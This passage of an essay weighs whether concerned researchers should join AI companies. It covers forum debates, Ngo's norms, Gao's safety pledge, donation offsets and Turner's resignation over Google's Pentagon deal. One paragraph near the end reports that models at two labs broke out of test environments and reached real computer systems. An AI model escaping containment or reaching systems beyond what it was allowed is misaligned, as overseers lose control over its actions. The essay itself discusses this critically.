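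A reply that concerns Lena more directly is that someone else would fill her job if she left. One forum user argued that the average replacement would be slightly less competent and much less worried about the risks. He thought that if many careful people had quit a few years ago, the companies would now disclose fewer dangerous incidents and push less for regulation. This argument uses replaceability consistently, because it compares both the good and the harm Lena does with what her replacement would do. But it supports staying only if she would do nothing useful elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and became a well-known public critic of the race to build advanced AI, and another forum user thought Kokotajlo had achieved more this way than he could have by staying.

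Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, described the difficulty of holding back. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit recalled, the group identified several promising ways to make language models more capable. They published none of them, continued their theoretical work, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Nobody gets credit for holding back, and even Kokotajlo's reputation for integrity depends on his having joined OpenAI, since few people would have noticed if he had turned the job down.

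A reader answered that a few million dollars is not worth a higher chance that everyone dies. Kulveit agreed but thought people rarely see the choice that way, because their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful. Clever people, in Kulveit's view, just find more sophisticated justifications. Kulveit meant this as an objection to asking individuals for more integrity, but it also supports Ngo's account of how the reasoning went wrong.

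### Ngo's proposed norms

Ngo asks individuals to demand honest public discussion of what happened, and to consider people's willingness to join it when deciding whom to work for or fund. He doesn't want an authority to judge researchers. He also proposes three standards.

The first principle is to choose as if you were choosing for many other people too, because they may copy you or reason in the same way. Lena would then ask what happens if everyone with her worries joins an AI company. Ngo thinks people who followed this principle would be much less likely to join unethical organizations to limit the harm, or to race because they believe they are the good guys. But the answer depends on what you expect to happen. One of his critics imagined everyone who fears AI leaving the companies, predicted that only people who didn't care would be left building it, and concluded that those who fear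 it should stay.

The second standard is to state publicly which beliefs a decision rests on, and to say so when one of them changes or proves wrong. Ngo uses Anthropic as an example. He thinks that if Amodei had said publicly that the company did not intend to push capabilities forward, its staff and the wider field could have responded properly when it began to do so. This standard is the most practical of the three because it leaves a record others can check. Lena might write down before she starts that she will leave if her company releases a model that her own team considers unsafe.

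The third is a willingness to give up money, prestige or power. Ngo thinks his field has too often treated donations to charity, or a vegan diet, as signs that a person can be trusted with power. He points to Bankman-Fried as proof that altruism and integrity are different. In this report's terms, the field accepted the wrong kind of moral credentials. Ngo thinks criticizing powerful people when few others will is much better evidence of integrity.

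These standards reflect a distrust of case-by-case calculation, which Yudkowsky and Hare shared. Several readers of Ngo's earlier essay objected that people can bend rules and virtues too. Someone who wants to stay at an AI company can choose a convenient rule, or a convenient reading of it. People who agree that honesty matters may disagree about whether it means never lying or making sure others aren't misled. They also disagree about whether there is any moral rule against making AI more capable.

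The best answer in that discussion was that rules are harder to change once a group has adopted them. If Lena's friends know she has promised not to work on capabilities, they will notice when she starts. But if she has promised only to do whatever has the best results, she can change her mind for bad reasons, and she and her friends may mistake this for a response to new evidence. This advantage of rules depends on the group having chosen a good one and on her friends being willing to speak up.

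### A pledge for safety staff and a price for harm

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed such a rule on the same forum in 2026. Signers of Gao's pledge would promise not to work on capabilities. They would take on a project, including one the company calls safety work, only if they judged that it does more good than harm. They would acknowledge that capabilities work may bring promotion and respect, and commit to resisting those rewards. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the leading companies whose views on safety the signers respect, and to open their plans to those people's criticism.

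Gao has never formally taken the pledge but claims to have roughly followed its terms during five years at OpenAI. The ban on capabilities work would have ruled out Ngo's main example, improving human-feedback training. The promise to weigh each project is weaker because the person making the estimate has the most to gain from a favorable answer. Staying in touch with outsiders is meant to correct for that.

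Some people on the forum thought the pledge too weak. One wrote that safety staff help an AI company whatever they work on, so they should quit. Another thought the pledge too strict and wanted signers to choose whatever would have the most impact, counting any boost to capabilities as a harm. The reply was that people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate the boost, so they need a rule that errs in the other direction.

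Someone proposed that employees of AI companies could offset the harm of their work by donating part of their income to safety causes. They asked what share would be enough and suggested figures from 1 percent of salary to more than 200 percent. One person guessed about 100 percent on average, estimating that a unit of safety work does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that money buys safety work so inefficiently that employees would have to donate most of their salary.

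The proposer favored 10 percent, having roughly estimated that companies were spending about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety. Putting a tenth of everyone's pay toward safety, the proposer reasoned, would bring the ratio down to ten to one. That would be correct only if pay were the whole capabilities budget. If pay were a fifth of it and the rest went on chips and electricity, the ratio would be about fifty to one.

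In principle, this kind of offset has an advantage over most offsets that philosophers discuss. AI threatens everyone, so a donation that lowered the risk by as much as Lena's work raised it would protect the same people she had endangered, as Meg's machine did when it cleaned the river her boat had polluted. But while Meg could measure the poison, Lena would have to guess both how much risk her work added and how much her donation removed, and nobody could compensate anyone if she guessed wrong. One participant said that helping to create something that could end the world has no practical offset, and Gao thought that some harms are impossible, or at least very difficult, to express in dollars.

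Another objection is that a safety researcher who donates to safety organizations is making the same bet twice. Lena took her job because she believes that a certain kind of research makes AI safer. If she gives money to groups that do the same kind of research, her donation helps only if her work does too. If she is wrong, her donation adds to the mistake. She would hedge better by giving to people who think she is wrong, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development.

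The most unusual suggestion was that Lena give everything she earns above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity. This wouldn't offset any harm her work might do, but it would remove her financial reason to believe the work is harmless. She would keep part of that reason if the money went to a cause she cared about. If the real danger is that pay distorts her judgment, giving the money away like this addresses it more directly than any donation to safety could.

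### Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind

One critic of Gao's pledge asked why anyone should expect people to keep it, given what had just happened at Google. In 2018, DeepMind and several of its leaders had promised not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government stopped doing business with it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later.

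Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from agreeing to similar terms. By his own account, he gathered about 250 signatures from colleagues, met Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body to enforce them. He sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner never received an evaluation of the proposal. In late April, news outlets reported that Google had signed, with non-binding wording on weapons and surveillance. Turner resigned. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no job when he published his account.

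Turner objected to a particular use of the technology that he could recognize when it came, whereas Lena's limit is the point at which her work does more harm than good, and she may never notice passing it. He didn't claim that leaving would prevent the harm, and he accepted that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that another company, xAI, would still have supplied its models. His departure achieved little by counterfactual reasoning, but he thought that staying to build the AI would amount to supporting uses he considered wrong. He also argued that each broken pledge makes the next one worth less.

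Turner's story is also evidence of how much influence careful people have inside a company, since he first tried to bring about change from there. Defenders of staying often argue that it gives them a say in decisions. Turner answered that the people who had a say had not obtained a single binding limit in the clearest case they were likely to face. But they did have some effect. Dean had publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and according to a press report that Turner quotes, signatures from Google researchers made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on the company. Google also withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Dean left Google that summer, though no public evidence connects his departure with the deal.

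The argument for taking part assumes that careful people inside the companies will recognize serious danger and be able to act on it. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In August, a source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The researcher whom Fortune quoted on the fear of competitors also said that more senior employees are more concerned.

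This supports the part of the argument about recognizing danger, since the people closest to the models seem to be among the most worried. It is less clear whether they can act on that worry, because pausing some evaluations is a much smaller step than withholding a model. If a company ever withholds a model because its staff insist, Lena will have a much better answer to Ngo than any estimate of her own impact. She may not have long to get that answer, since Marks expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI systems take over more of the research.
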